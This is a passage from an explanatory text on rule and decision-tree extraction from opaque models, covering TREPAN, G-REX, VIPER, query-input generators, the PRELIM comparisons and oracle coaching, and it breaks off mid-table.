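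The generated inputs should resemble real ones, so TREPAN models how the values of each feature are distributed in the training data. For features with a fixed set of values, it counts how often each value occurs. For numerical features, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every observed value and adds the bumps up. TREPAN then draws a value for each feature separately, so each value is realistic but the combination may not be. For example, an invented applicant could be 20 years old with 30 years in the same job. The version in Craven's thesis models the distributions again at every node, so that they describe the inputs that reach that node.

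Each new input must also satisfy every test on the path to the node. If those tests are "no missed payment" and "income above 30,000", every invented applicant passes both, and only the other features vary freely. The queries therefore go to the part of the input space where the algorithm has to make its next decision.

### Choosing the tests

TREPAN first looks for the simple test with the best gain ratio, the measure used in C4.5. It then tries to improve this test by adding conditions one at a time, and each addition either leaves M unchanged or raises it by one. For example, it might move from "no missed payment" to the stricter 2-of-{no missed payment, income above 30,000}, and then to the more lenient 2-of-{no missed payment, income above 30,000, two years in the same job}. The search is greedy, meaning it takes whatever looks best at each step, so it can miss a good combination whose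 first step looks unpromising.

TREPAN does not let tests on the same path share a feature if those tests can be satisfied in several ways, because it has to generate inputs that satisfy all of them. If M-of-N tests shared features, finding such inputs could be the same NP-hard problem that makes exact extraction difficult. When the tests have no features in common, TREPAN can satisfy each one separately.

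### Which node comes first

C4.5 finishes one branch of a tree before it starts on the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the greatest potential to increase fidelity. For a node n, the priority is

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. Suppose that 30% of inputs reach one node, and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them. The priority of this node is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. Only 10% of inputs reach another node, but fidelity there is 70%, so its priority is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. TREPAN expands the second node first, although it covers only a third as many inputs.

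The formula gives the share of all inputs that both reach the node and get different answers from the tree and the network, so the values for all the leaves add up to 1 minus the fidelity of the whole tree. Work on the second node can raise the tree's fidelity by up to 3 percentage points, and work on the first by up to 1.5. The actual gains may be smaller, because the formula does not account for how hard the disagreements are to remove.

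### When to stop

TREPAN stops splitting a node when a statistical test indicates that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. In the experiments, the test required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs shared an answer, and TREPAN generated as many inputs as the test needed. If the answers are unanimous, about 59 inputs are enough, because a network that gave a different answer for 5% of the inputs would produce 59 identical answers in a row with a probability of only $0.95^{59} = 0.048$. Unlike Thrun's proofs, which allow no exceptions, this test can leave a small region in a leaf where the network answers differently.

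TREPAN also limits the number of tests in the whole tree, which was 15 in the experiments. Because TREPAN deals with the largest remaining disagreement first, this limit lets the user trade fidelity for a smaller tree. Craven found no way to control that trade-off in the earlier methods he reviewed.

### TREPAN against trees learned from the data

Craven and Shavlik used four data sets: 303 heart patients, the 468 DNA sequences from the promoter problem, 20,000 pieces of DNA that may or may not code for proteins, and the voting records of 435 members of Congress. They removed the vote on freezing physicians' fees from the voting data to make the problem harder. For comparison, they also trained trees on the original labels with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests as TREPAN does.

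| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, networks | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy, TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy, ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy, C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Fidelity, TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

The networks were the most accurate on every data set, and TREPAN's trees came second. TREPAN's lead over the other trees is statistically significant on all of them except promoters. M-of-N tests alone cannot explain this lead, because ID2-of-3 had them too, but the table does not separate the effect of the network's labels from that of the additional inputs. The gain over C4.5 was largest on the smallest data set (10.8 points on heart disease) and smallest on the largest (1.1 points on protein coding). This fits the idea that queries help most when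 training examples are scarce, though four data sets are too few to settle it.

For tree size, the result depends on whether one counts tests or symbols, since an M-of-N test has N symbols.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Tests, ID2-of-3 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| Tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
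| Symbols, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| Symbols, ID2-of-3 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |
| Symbols, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees always have the fewest tests, but on promoters they have twice as many symbols as C4.5's. On protein coding, TREPAN's trees did slightly better with ten tests than C4.5's did with 155. Craven and Shavlik conclude from these counts that their trees are as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they did not test this on readers.

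The algorithm does not require the oracle to be a particular kind of neural network, or even a neural network. In his thesis, Craven also extracted trees from groups of networks, a network for exchange rates, and a network that controls elevators.

### Evolving rules with G-REX

Johansson and Niklasson used TREPAN in 2002 to explain networks that predict the effect of car advertising. The extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data but still rather complicated. They and König therefore proposed G-REX (Genetic Rule Extraction) in 2003. In 2004 they extended it to new kinds of rules in *The Truth is in There* and tested it on the same problem.

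G-REX uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate rules and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It then creates the next generation by recombining parts of the candidates and making random changes, and candidates with high scores are more likely to be used. The user chooses the building blocks, such as "and", "or", "greater than" and the names of the features, and this choice determines whether the program produces Boolean rules, decision trees or fuzzy rules.

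The fitness function in these experiments rewards fidelity and penalises length. Suppose each condition lowers the score by 0.01. A rule with eight conditions and 92% fidelity scores 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, while a rule with two conditions and 88% fidelity scores higher, at 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86. A higher penalty gives shorter rules, so the user can directly set the balance between fidelity and readability. The function could also include accuracy on examples with known answers.

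The advertising data came from weekly interviews about four car brands, with 100 weeks for training and 50 for testing. One task was to predict, four weeks ahead, whether a week would be "good", meaning that the share of people who remembered a brand's advertising would be higher than in about two thirds of the training weeks. The opaque model was a group of eleven networks. Johansson and colleagues also used boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree concentrates on the earlier trees' errors, both as a competitor and as a second oracle. This table shows the average accuracy over the four brands:

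| Model | Brand mentioned first | Brand mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 82% | 84% |
| Single tree (C5.0) | 62% | 70% |
| Boosted trees | 67% | 77% |
| G-REX, Boolean rules from the networks | 85% | 84% |
| G-REX, Boolean rules from the boosted trees | 68% | 73% |
| G-REX, fuzzy rules from the networks | 85% | 84% |

The extracted rules were about as good as their oracle. Rules extracted from the networks did well, while those the same program extracted from the boosted trees did not. Some rules were very short, such as a fuzzy rule for Ford that predicts a good week when television spending is "rather high" and the effect in the latest week is "very high". Each feature has a degree of highness between 0 and 1. "Very" squares this degree, so 0.9 becomes 0.81. "And" takes the lower of the two degrees, and the prediction is "good" if the result passes a threshold that evolved together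 with the rule.

An extracted rule can predict better than its oracle and still describe it only roughly. For Hyundai, in the task about the brand mentioned first, the networks were right in 74% of the weeks and the Boolean rule in 94%. Johansson and colleagues give no fidelity figures, but these accuracies imply that the rule disagreed with the networks in 20% to 32% of the weeks, so fidelity was between 68% and 80%. The test covered only 50 weeks, so the difference in accuracy amounts to ten weeks.

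In a second task, the models predicted the size of the effect about a year ahead. The networks' average R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, was 0.73 for first mentions and 0.71 for any mention. G-REX's trees averaged 0.61 and 0.67, and trees learned directly from the data averaged 0.47 and 0.53.

### Five criteria

By 1999, researchers had been working on extraction methods for nearly a decade. That year, Craven and Shavlik complained in a working paper, *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, that the methods had had less impact than they should have. Johansson and colleagues judged G-REX by the paper's five criteria, which overlap with those of the 1995 survey.

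| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence for G-REX in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions for new cases | Close to the networks, better than standard trees |
| Comprehensibility | People can understand the result | Often only a few conditions |
| Fidelity | Agreement with the opaque model | Similar accuracy, but no direct measurement |
| Scalability | How running time and readability change with larger networks, more features and more training data | Slow, and no test on a large data set |
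| Generality | No need for a special architecture or training procedure | Works on networks and boosted trees |

According to Craven and Shavlik, researchers had often neglected scalability and generality. Their definition of scalability includes readability, because a method that stays fast on large problems but returns unreadable rules would be of little use. They also called for "anytime" methods, which a user can interrupt to get the best result so far. Genetic programming has this property because the current population always contains a best candidate.

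Johansson later made stronger claims for G-REX in his doctoral thesis. He reports that its rules are significantly more accurate and compact than those of C5.0, CART and several well-known extraction methods, and calls it the algorithm to benchmark against.

### DEXiRE-EVO

*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DEXiRE-EVO, an evolutionary extraction method, and applied it to 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms. The opaque model was built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and predicted bankruptcy a year ahead. An earlier method, DEXiRE, extracted rules from the hidden layers of neural networks. XGBoost has no such layers, so in this study both DEXiRE and DEXiRE-EVO learned from the model's inputs and predictions.

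DEXiRE-EVO evolves lists of rules toward two separate goals instead of a single fitness score. The goals are fidelity and agreement with a second explanation technique, Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which estimates how much each feature matters to a given prediction. The program keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal without doing worse on the other, then picks one of them for its fidelity. The population has 120 candidates, and evolution runs for up to 500 generations but stops early after 25 generations without progress.

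Only about 1.4% of the yearly records precede a bankruptcy, so Fabbretti and colleagues do not measure fidelity as the plain share of matching answers. They take the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced fidelity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firms flagged by both}}{\text{firms flagged by XGBoost}} + \frac{\text{firms cleared by both}}{\text{firms cleared by XGBoost}}\right)$$

If XGBoost flagged 10% of the firms, a rule list that flagged none would agree with it on 90% of them but have a balanced fidelity of only 0.5. DEXiRE-EVO's balanced fidelity averaged 0.856 and DEXiRE's averaged 0.832. DEXiRE-EVO also agreed much more closely with CIU (0.684 compared with 0.444), which is unsurprising because it optimises this agreement directly.

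One of the published rule lists, with a balanced fidelity of 0.853, flags a firm in either of two cases:

- Its retained earnings are below −8% of total assets, and it is at least 9 but under 41 years old.
- Its cash flow is at most 2% of total assets, and it is at least 9 years old.

Fabbretti and colleagues find this economically sensible, because unusual financial ratios are common in very young firms and a clearer warning in mature ones. Taken literally, though, the list never flags a firm less than nine years old, however weak its finances. Anyone relying on it would need to check whether XGBoost really treats young firms this way or whether the rules get those firms wrong.

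Fidelity was slightly higher, at 0.859, for a version of XGBoost without information about the wider economy. That version itself predicted less accurately, with a balanced accuracy of 0.879 compared with 0.901 for the standard version.

### NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) presents an evolutionary method that shares its name with a method from the 1990s. It builds on EVOTER, a program that evolves rule sets from labelled data, and replaces the true labels with a neural network's answers. Each rule predicts a class and has a weight. When several rules apply to a case, the method chooses the class with the highest total weight. When no rule matches, it uses a fallback class.

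The tests used medical data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues trained each network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the cases, leaving out those with extreme values, and then tested the models on both ordinary and extreme cases. In one experiment, fitness was simply fidelity. In another, the program also tried to keep the number of conditions low. For the 80% split and ordinary cases, the averages over ten runs were:

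| Data set | Conditions, fidelity only | Conditions, fidelity and brevity | Accuracy, fidelity only | Accuracy, fidelity and brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 72.4% |

Almost all of the conditions were therefore unnecessary for accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues do not report the short rules' fidelity on test cases, meaning how often they agree with the network, but for breast cancer it can be worked out or bounded from the other figures. The network made no errors on the ordinary cases, so the rules' fidelity there equals their accuracy, 94.7%. On the extreme cases the short rules were more accurate than the network (92.5% against 75.9%) because they often disagreed with it, and their fidelity was between 68.4% and 83.4%.

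Kodavanti and colleagues repeat the argument that a network smooths out noise and so provides better labels than the original data. When fidelity was the only goal, NeuroRule was more accurate than EVOTER in 15 of 18 comparisons. When brevity was also a goal, it was more accurate in only 8. A preference for short rules may protect against noise as well as a network's labels do. The claim that NeuroRule's short rule sets are consistently smaller than EVOTER's also fails for diabetes, where they were larger for two of the three splits.

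The last experiment assumed that the training data were no longer available. The program drew random values from the range of each feature and had the network label them. On ordinary cases, the resulting rules were on average 3.8 points less accurate than rules evolved on the real inputs.

### Language models as oracles

Query-based extraction can be applied to a language model of any size because it never examines the weights. Finding features for the rules is harder. A loan application already lists features such as income and payment history, but text has no such ready-made list. Someone has to decide which properties of a text the rules can use, and then produce texts in which those properties vary.

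The gender-bias case study in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* is one example. Such a tree explains a language model's answers to only one kind of question. Kodavanti and colleagues leave language to future work. They suggest starting with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models convert their inputs into, and looking for rules that relate those numbers to properties people recognise.

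## Which inputs the opaque model is asked to label

An oracle labels any input, even an applicant who could not exist. The tree learner gives all these labels equal weight, so it places its tests where the queries are dense. If the tree is limited to eight leaves, each test that separates cases that could not occur leaves one fewer for real ones. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A tree can match the oracle on 95% of the query inputs but on a much smaller share of the cases that occur in practice.

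### The training inputs again

The simplest choice is to have the opaque model relabel the examples it learned from. These inputs are realistic, but relabelling adds no new ones, and the labels may hardly change. Random forests and boosted trees often reproduce nearly all of their training labels. If the model reproduces every one, the tree learner receives the original data and returns the same tree it would have without an oracle. Relabelling helps only where the model disagrees with its training data, for example because it predicts the right class for a mislabelled example. Soft labels contain more information, since they distinguish a 55% "grant" from a 99% one.

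The Re-RX method keeps only the training examples that the opaque model classifies correctly. The opaque model's predictions are therefore used only to filter the examples, which keep their original labels.

### One feature at a time

Uniform sampling draws each feature at random between its lowest and highest value in the training data, so a single extreme value can make most of the samples unrealistic. If one applicant earns 1,000,000 and all the others earn less than 50,000, about 95% of the sampled incomes lie above 50,000. Estimating a density for each feature, as TREPAN does, largely avoids this problem, but can still produce unrealistic combinations of feature values.

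The table groups 100 invented applicants by age and years of work. The first number in each cell is the count of applicants, and the second is the expected number of queries if a program draws 100 ages and 100 work histories independently.

| Age | 0–9 years | 10–19 years | 20–29 years | 30–39 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 25 / 7.5 | 0 / 6.25 | 0 / 6.25 | 0 / 5 |
| 30–39 | 5 / 7.5 | 20 / 6.25 | 0 / 6.25 | 0 / 5 |
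| 40–49 | 0 / 7.5 | 5 / 6.25 | 20 / 6.25 | 0 / 5 |
| 50–59 | 0 / 7.5 | 0 / 6.25 | 5 / 6.25 | 20 / 5 |

Both features have exactly the right distribution, yet only 45 of the 100 queries fall in cells that contain real applicants. Five queries describe people in their twenties with at least 30 years of work. The oracle's training data contained no such person, so its answer there depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and the tree may use a test to reproduce that answer. The share of unrealistic queries grows quickly with the number of features. With ten independent pairs like this one, the share of queries that are realistic in every pair is $0.45^{10}$, or about one in 2,900.

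### Whole cases

The remedy is to model the features jointly. Kernel density estimation can do this if each bump surrounds a whole training case instead of a single value. A new input is then a real case with a small random change to every feature. Arzamasov and colleagues describe three relatives of this method:

- ANN-DT, an extraction method from 1999, draws points uniformly from a ball around each training case.
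- SMOTE, which people normally use to create more examples of a rare class, picks one of a case's nearest neighbours and draws each feature at random between the two cases.
- MUNGE, which comes from work on model compression, finds a case's nearest neighbour and randomly shifts some of the features. The shifts are larger when the neighbour is further away.

All of these stay close to the data, so a 25-year-old keeps a short work history. How much to change the inputs is a matter of judgement, because tiny changes mostly reproduce the training inputs and large ones produce impossible applicants again.

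A Gaussian mixture instead describes the data as a weighted sum of k bell-shaped clouds:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, \mathcal{N}(x; \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the share of cases that belong to cloud i, $\mu_i$ is the cloud's centre and $\Sigma_i$ describes its shape. With a full matrix $\Sigma_i$, a cloud can be tilted to follow a correlation. A diagonal matrix doesn't allow this tilt, so the mixture needs several small clouds along the slope. However, a full matrix has many more numbers to estimate (210 instead of 20 for 20 features), and they are hard to estimate from 100 training examples.

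### Near the decision boundary

If an oracle refuses an applicant with an income of 28,000 and accepts an otherwise identical one with 34,000, its answer for 31,000 cuts the uncertainty about the threshold in half. A query at 80,000 would probably add nothing. Junqué de Fortuny and Martens (2014), in *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, built the method ALPA on this idea. An earlier method by Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) was specific to support vector machines, a type of classifier defined by the training examples closest to its boundary. ALPA works with any opaque model that reports how confident it is. Its generator has four steps:

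1. Take the training inputs about which the opaque model is least certain.
2. For each of them, find the nearest input to which the model gives a different answer.
3. Sort these pairs by distance, closest first.
4. Place a new point on the line between the two members of each pair, and repeat until there are enough points.

Junqué de Fortuny and Martens extracted trees and rules from neural networks, support vector machines and random forests on 25 data sets. They report significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than with ordinary rule learning.

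The drawback is that borderline cases are more common among the queries than in real data. A large tree can use the extra points to trace the boundary in detail, but a small tree has room for only a few rough splits, and the best choice of splits depends on how many real cases fall on each side.

### Sampling while the tree grows

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, combined a Gaussian mixture with TREPAN's practice of drawing new inputs at every node:

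1. Fit a mixture with diagonal matrices to the training inputs.
2. Draw inputs from the mixture, have the opaque model label them and choose the best first test.
3. At each new leaf, draw fresh inputs from the part of the mixture that satisfies all the tests on the path to that leaf. Label them and choose the next test.
4. Continue until the tree has the desired size.

The diagonal matrices make step 3 easy. Each test on a path limits a single feature, and the features are independent within a cloud, so the program can draw each feature separately from a bell curve cut off at its limits. Every draw therefore passes the tests, even deep in the tree. Before drawing, the program chooses a cloud at random, with each cloud's weight multiplied by the share of the cloud that passes the tests. Suppose two clouds have equal weight, and 10% of the first and 60% of the second lie above an income of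 30,000. After the test "income above 30,000", the first cloud's weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%, and the second's is about 86%.

*Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter companion paper by the same researchers, states that with enough samples the tree converges to the exact greedy tree, which the procedure would build if it had the opaque model's outputs over the whole mixture. Enough samples remove the error due to limited sampling, but a small tree may still be a poor copy of the opaque model. The guarantee applies only to the fitted mixture, which may differ from the real cases.

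They tested the method on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and on a controller for cart-pole, a task where a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The trees were substantially more accurate than those of several baselines, and readers in a user study found them at least as easy to interpret. One tree revealed a causal problem in the diabetes model, which a physician confirmed. "Accurate" here probably means faithful to the opaque model, since Arzamasov and colleagues cite this paper as one that does not measure accuracy against the true answers.

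### Copying a controller

A controller, or policy, chooses an action for each state of its surroundings, and each action influences the next state. If the oracle labels only the states it visits, the tree has no training examples for states that a good oracle never reaches, and a wrong action can take the tree into those states. Suppose the tree agrees with the oracle on 99% of the states the oracle visits, and a single wrong action is enough to leave the oracle's usual path. The chance of still being on that path after 200 steps is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

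Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken there, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the training states gradually shift towards those that the learner's own behaviour produces.

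DAgger treats all mistakes as equal, which can be misleading. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a small example in which the policy with higher fidelity to the oracle performs much worse. The oracle walks left along a corridor and steps down at one spot to collect a reward of T. The policy "always left" differs from the oracle only at that spot, where it keeps walking and earns nothing. The policy "always right" differs from the oracle almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward at the other end that is less than one point below T.

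Their algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by how much is at stake there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the total reward the oracle can expect from state s onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. With the pole nearly upright, $V$ might be 100 and the worst $Q$ 99, for a weight of 1. With the pole about to fall, the worst $Q$ might be 2, for a weight of 98. The algorithm runs as follows:

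1. Let the oracle act for a number of episodes and record each state with the oracle's action.
2. Draw a new training set from all the records so far, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
3. Train a decision tree on it.
4. Let the tree act, have the oracle label the states that the tree reached, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

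On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes. The oracle was a neural network that reads the screen, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. The network and the tree both reached the maximum score of 21. Reaching that score took 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger, while a score of 20 took 127 and 3,459. In cart-pole, a VIPER tree with a single test kept the pole up for the full 200 steps. A simulated running robot was harder. The tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

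Nobody can read a tree of that size, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees because a computer can check them. In a simplified version of Pong, they tried to prove that a 31-node tree never loses, but the check found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. After they added one test at the top of the tree, the proof succeeded in under five seconds. The original network did not make this mistake, so copying the network into a tree had introduced it. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, not to the network.

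*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's extracted policy performs poorly whenever a tree can't approximate the expert well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't offer the best performance for their size.

### Three sources of states compared

*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to collect training states for seven control tasks. Each method used 30,000 states.

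The first approach takes the inputs from the oracle's own episodes. A good oracle quickly swings a pendulum upright and then holds it there, so most of the records show almost the same state and few show how to recover from a bad one.

The second draws random states from a box slightly larger than the region the oracle visited, which can again produce impossible combinations. The pendulum's angle θ enters the model as cos θ and sin θ, and two numbers drawn independently almost never belong to the same angle. Engelhardt and colleagues avoided this by drawing the angle first, but other tasks may have constraints that are harder to spot. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, the oracle gave arbitrary answers in a corner of the box that its episodes never reached, and the trees learned them.

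The third, ITER, resembles DAgger. It starts with 20,000 states from the oracle. In each round it trains ten trees, has the oracle label 1,000 of the states visited by the best tree found so far, and adds them to the data.

The table shows how deep a tree had to be to solve each task. The trees had oblique tests, which use weighted sums of features. "None" means no depth up to ten was enough.

| Task | Oracle's episodes | Random states in a box | ITER |
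|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | none | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | none | none | 7 |
| LunarLander | none | 2 | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |

ITER was the only method that solved all seven tasks, but it needed oblique trees as well as better queries. With ordinary tests on one feature, it failed on two tasks and clearly improved on using the oracle's episodes only for the pendulum. The oblique trees are compact, with 31 parameters for LunarLander compared with 9,797 in its oracle. But each of the LunarLander tree's three tests adds up eight weighted quantities, such as speeds and angles. Engelhardt and colleagues didn't test whether people can understand such trees.

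On six of the seven tasks, at least one ITER tree scored higher than its oracle. Engelhardt and colleagues think this is because the oracles' decision regions are needlessly complicated and a small tree can't copy their irregularities. Selecting trees by the reward they earn may also help, since the oracle's labels don't contain that information.

ITER also takes about ten times as long as the first method. It needs an oracle that is still available to label new inputs, whereas the first method can work from old records. Visiting unusual states isn't sufficient on its own. When Engelhardt and colleagues collected states while the oracle was still learning and had the finished oracle label them, the resulting trees were not successful.

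### When extraction beats learning directly

Outside control tasks, a tree can usually learn from the original data without an oracle. Several researchers had reported that extracted models were more accurate than models learned directly from the data. In *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, Löfström and Johansson (2005) remarked that if this were always true, nobody would have a reason to choose a less accurate technique just to get a transparent model. They asked whether they could predict when extraction would produce a more accurate model.

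The experiment used 27 public data sets and the tree learner CART. In each comparison, one tree learned from the true labels and another, the extracted tree, learned from an opaque model's predictions, so any difference in accuracy came from the labels. Each of the 50 rounds used a different division of the data and trained six models, five of them neural networks or groups of networks. A data set counted as suitable if the extracted tree was more accurate in more than half of the comparisons. The whole experiment ran twice, once with the original features and once with all features recoded as yes-or-no questions.

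A further decision tree then tried to predict suitability from properties such as the number of examples and classes. Converted from percentages, the results are:

| Comparison | Suitable data sets, of 27 | Correct predictions | Correct if one always predicts "unsuitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, best opaque model | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| Recoded features, best opaque model | 11 | 20 | 16 |
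| Original features, all six models | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Recoded features, all six models | 7 | 25 | 20 |

Extraction did not help on most data sets. The bottom two rows are a somewhat unfair test, because the sixth model was a CART tree and a copy of a tree is unlikely to beat the original. But even with the best opaque model, extraction won on only 10 or 11 data sets.

The predictions worked well in only one of the four settings, where extraction tended to help on data sets with many examples per class but few per feature. This is a weak basis for a general rule, because there were only 27 cases to learn from and the tree setting differed from row to row. Löfström and Johansson expected a specialised extraction method to do better than CART.

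Arzamasov and colleagues found other reasons to doubt the earlier claims. Of the 21 methods they reviewed, five, including ALPA, had improved accuracy in their original publications. In four of these studies, the researchers had not limited the size of the extracted model, and a tree with hundreds of leaves may be more accurate but is no longer transparent. They also had not tuned the directly learned model, which made it easy to beat. The fifth study avoided both faults but used only data from computer experiments, where the distribution of the inputs is known.

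### The PRELIM experiments

Arzamasov and colleagues used their PRELIM framework to compare the generators under equal conditions. They used 30 data sets with numerical features and two classes, drew training sets of 100 and 400 examples, and repeated each experiment 25 times. The oracles were random forests and boosted trees. For most generators, the real and invented examples totaled 100,000 for decision trees and 10,000 for other models.

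Some trees were limited to eight leaves, and rule lists were limited to eight rules. For the other trees, the number of leaves was set by cross-validation, and the extracted tree could have no more leaves than the tuned tree learned directly from the data.

Without these controls, almost every generator improved the trees. With them, and with 400 training examples, six generators tended to make the trees worse than direct learning:

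- uniform sampling;
- a normal distribution for each feature;
- a kernel density for each feature, as in TREPAN;
- sampling from the regions defined by the rules of an ensemble, as in the method CMM;
- ALPA's points near the boundary;
- ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE.

They explain that some generators help only models with many rules. This fits the example of the impossible applicants, since a small tree, unlike a large one, has too few tests to waste any on them.

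Four generators consistently raised accuracy and fidelity with almost no change in tree size: joint kernel density estimation, SMOTE, MUNGE and the balls from ANN-DT. They also improved the rule lists. Only the balls had been proposed for this kind of extraction before. Joint kernel density estimation closed 20% to 60% of the accuracy gap between the directly learned model and the oracle. For example, if a directly learned tree had 80% accuracy and its oracle 85%, the extracted tree would have 81% to 83%.

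The gain is an average, and extraction still lost fairly often. The tuned trees won between 460 and 483 of about 750 comparisons, lost between 180 and 207, and tied the rest, depending on the oracle and the size of the training set. With 400 examples and a random forest as the oracle, the rule learner IREP won 535 and lost 215, and its successor RIPPER won 490 and lost 258.

The most detailed figures concern subgroup discovery, which looks for a single rule that picks out a large group with an unusually high share of one class. Its quality measure multiplies the share of cases that the rule covers by the difference between the class's share in the group and its share overall. A rule that covers 30% of cases, of which 65% are positive compared with 40% overall, scores 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. These are the averages for one of the two search algorithms, with boosted trees as the oracle and soft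 labels:

| Query inputs | 100 training examples | 400 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (learned directly) | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Training inputs again | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Uniform | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Kernel density per feature | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| Gaussian mixture, diagonal | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Gaussian mixture, any shape | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Near the boundary (ALPA) | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Joint kernel density | 7.9% | 9.1% |
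| Balls around training cases | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| MUNGE | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| SMOTE | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Real unlabelled cases | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Both Gaussian mixtures did worse than using no oracle, so modelling the features jointly is not enough. The successful generators all start from individual real cases. The poor result for diagonal mixtures may not apply to the 2017 algorithm by Bastani, Kim and Bastani, which uses such a mixture but draws new inputs at every node, whereas PRELIM drew them all at once.

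The last row comes from a test in which the oracle labelled real cases whose true answers the learner did not see. The real cases did best in both columns. Decision trees also tended to be more accurate with them than with cases from joint kernel density estimation, although the real cases never outnumbered the invented ones. Arzamasov and colleagues take this as evidence that it is important to capture how features occur together.

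## Oracle coaching

In the experiments by Arzamasov and colleagues, the best query inputs were real cases without known answers. Anyone who needs predictions for a particular batch already has such cases, as a bank does when deciding on this week's loan applications. In oracle coaching, an opaque model labels these cases, called production data, and a transparent model learns from the labels to predict the same cases.

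Johansson, Sönströd and Löfström (2010), in *Oracle Coached Decision Trees and Lists*, introduced the method under this name. It has three steps:

1. Train a powerful opaque model, the oracle, on the labelled training data.
2. Have the oracle predict an answer for every case in the production data.
3. Train a transparent model on the production data with these answers, usually together with the training data.

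The transparent model then makes the predictions for the production data. The oracle already predicted all of those cases in step 2, but the final answers now come from rules a person can read. If the bank refuses an applicant, it can name the tests that actually produced the decision. In terms of Zhou's distinction, the opaque model is a tool for getting the tree, which is the end product.

Oracle coaching requires the production inputs to be available before the tree is built. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) describe this as a very common situation, but the requirement excludes some uses. For example, it excludes a card company that must approve or block each payment within a second, because its production data arrive one case at a time.

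### Three sources of training data

The idea predates the term "oracle coaching". In *Rule Extraction from Opaque Models*, Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2006) argued that extraction algorithms should learn from "oracle data", meaning test inputs paired with the opaque model's predictions. On 17 public data sets, rules extracted from oracle data alone were significantly more accurate than rules extracted by the same algorithm from training data. They also beat standard decision trees, and they were more compact.

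Johansson and Niklasson (2009), in *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides*, extended the term "oracle data" to training inputs with the oracle's predictions. That gives three possible sources for a tree:

- T, the training inputs with their true answers;
- R, the same training inputs relabelled by the oracle;
- P, the test inputs, which stand in for production data, with the oracle's answers.

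There are seven ways to use one, two or all three of these, and Johansson and Niklasson tested seven combinations.

| Sources | What the tree learns from | Familiar name |
|---|---|---|
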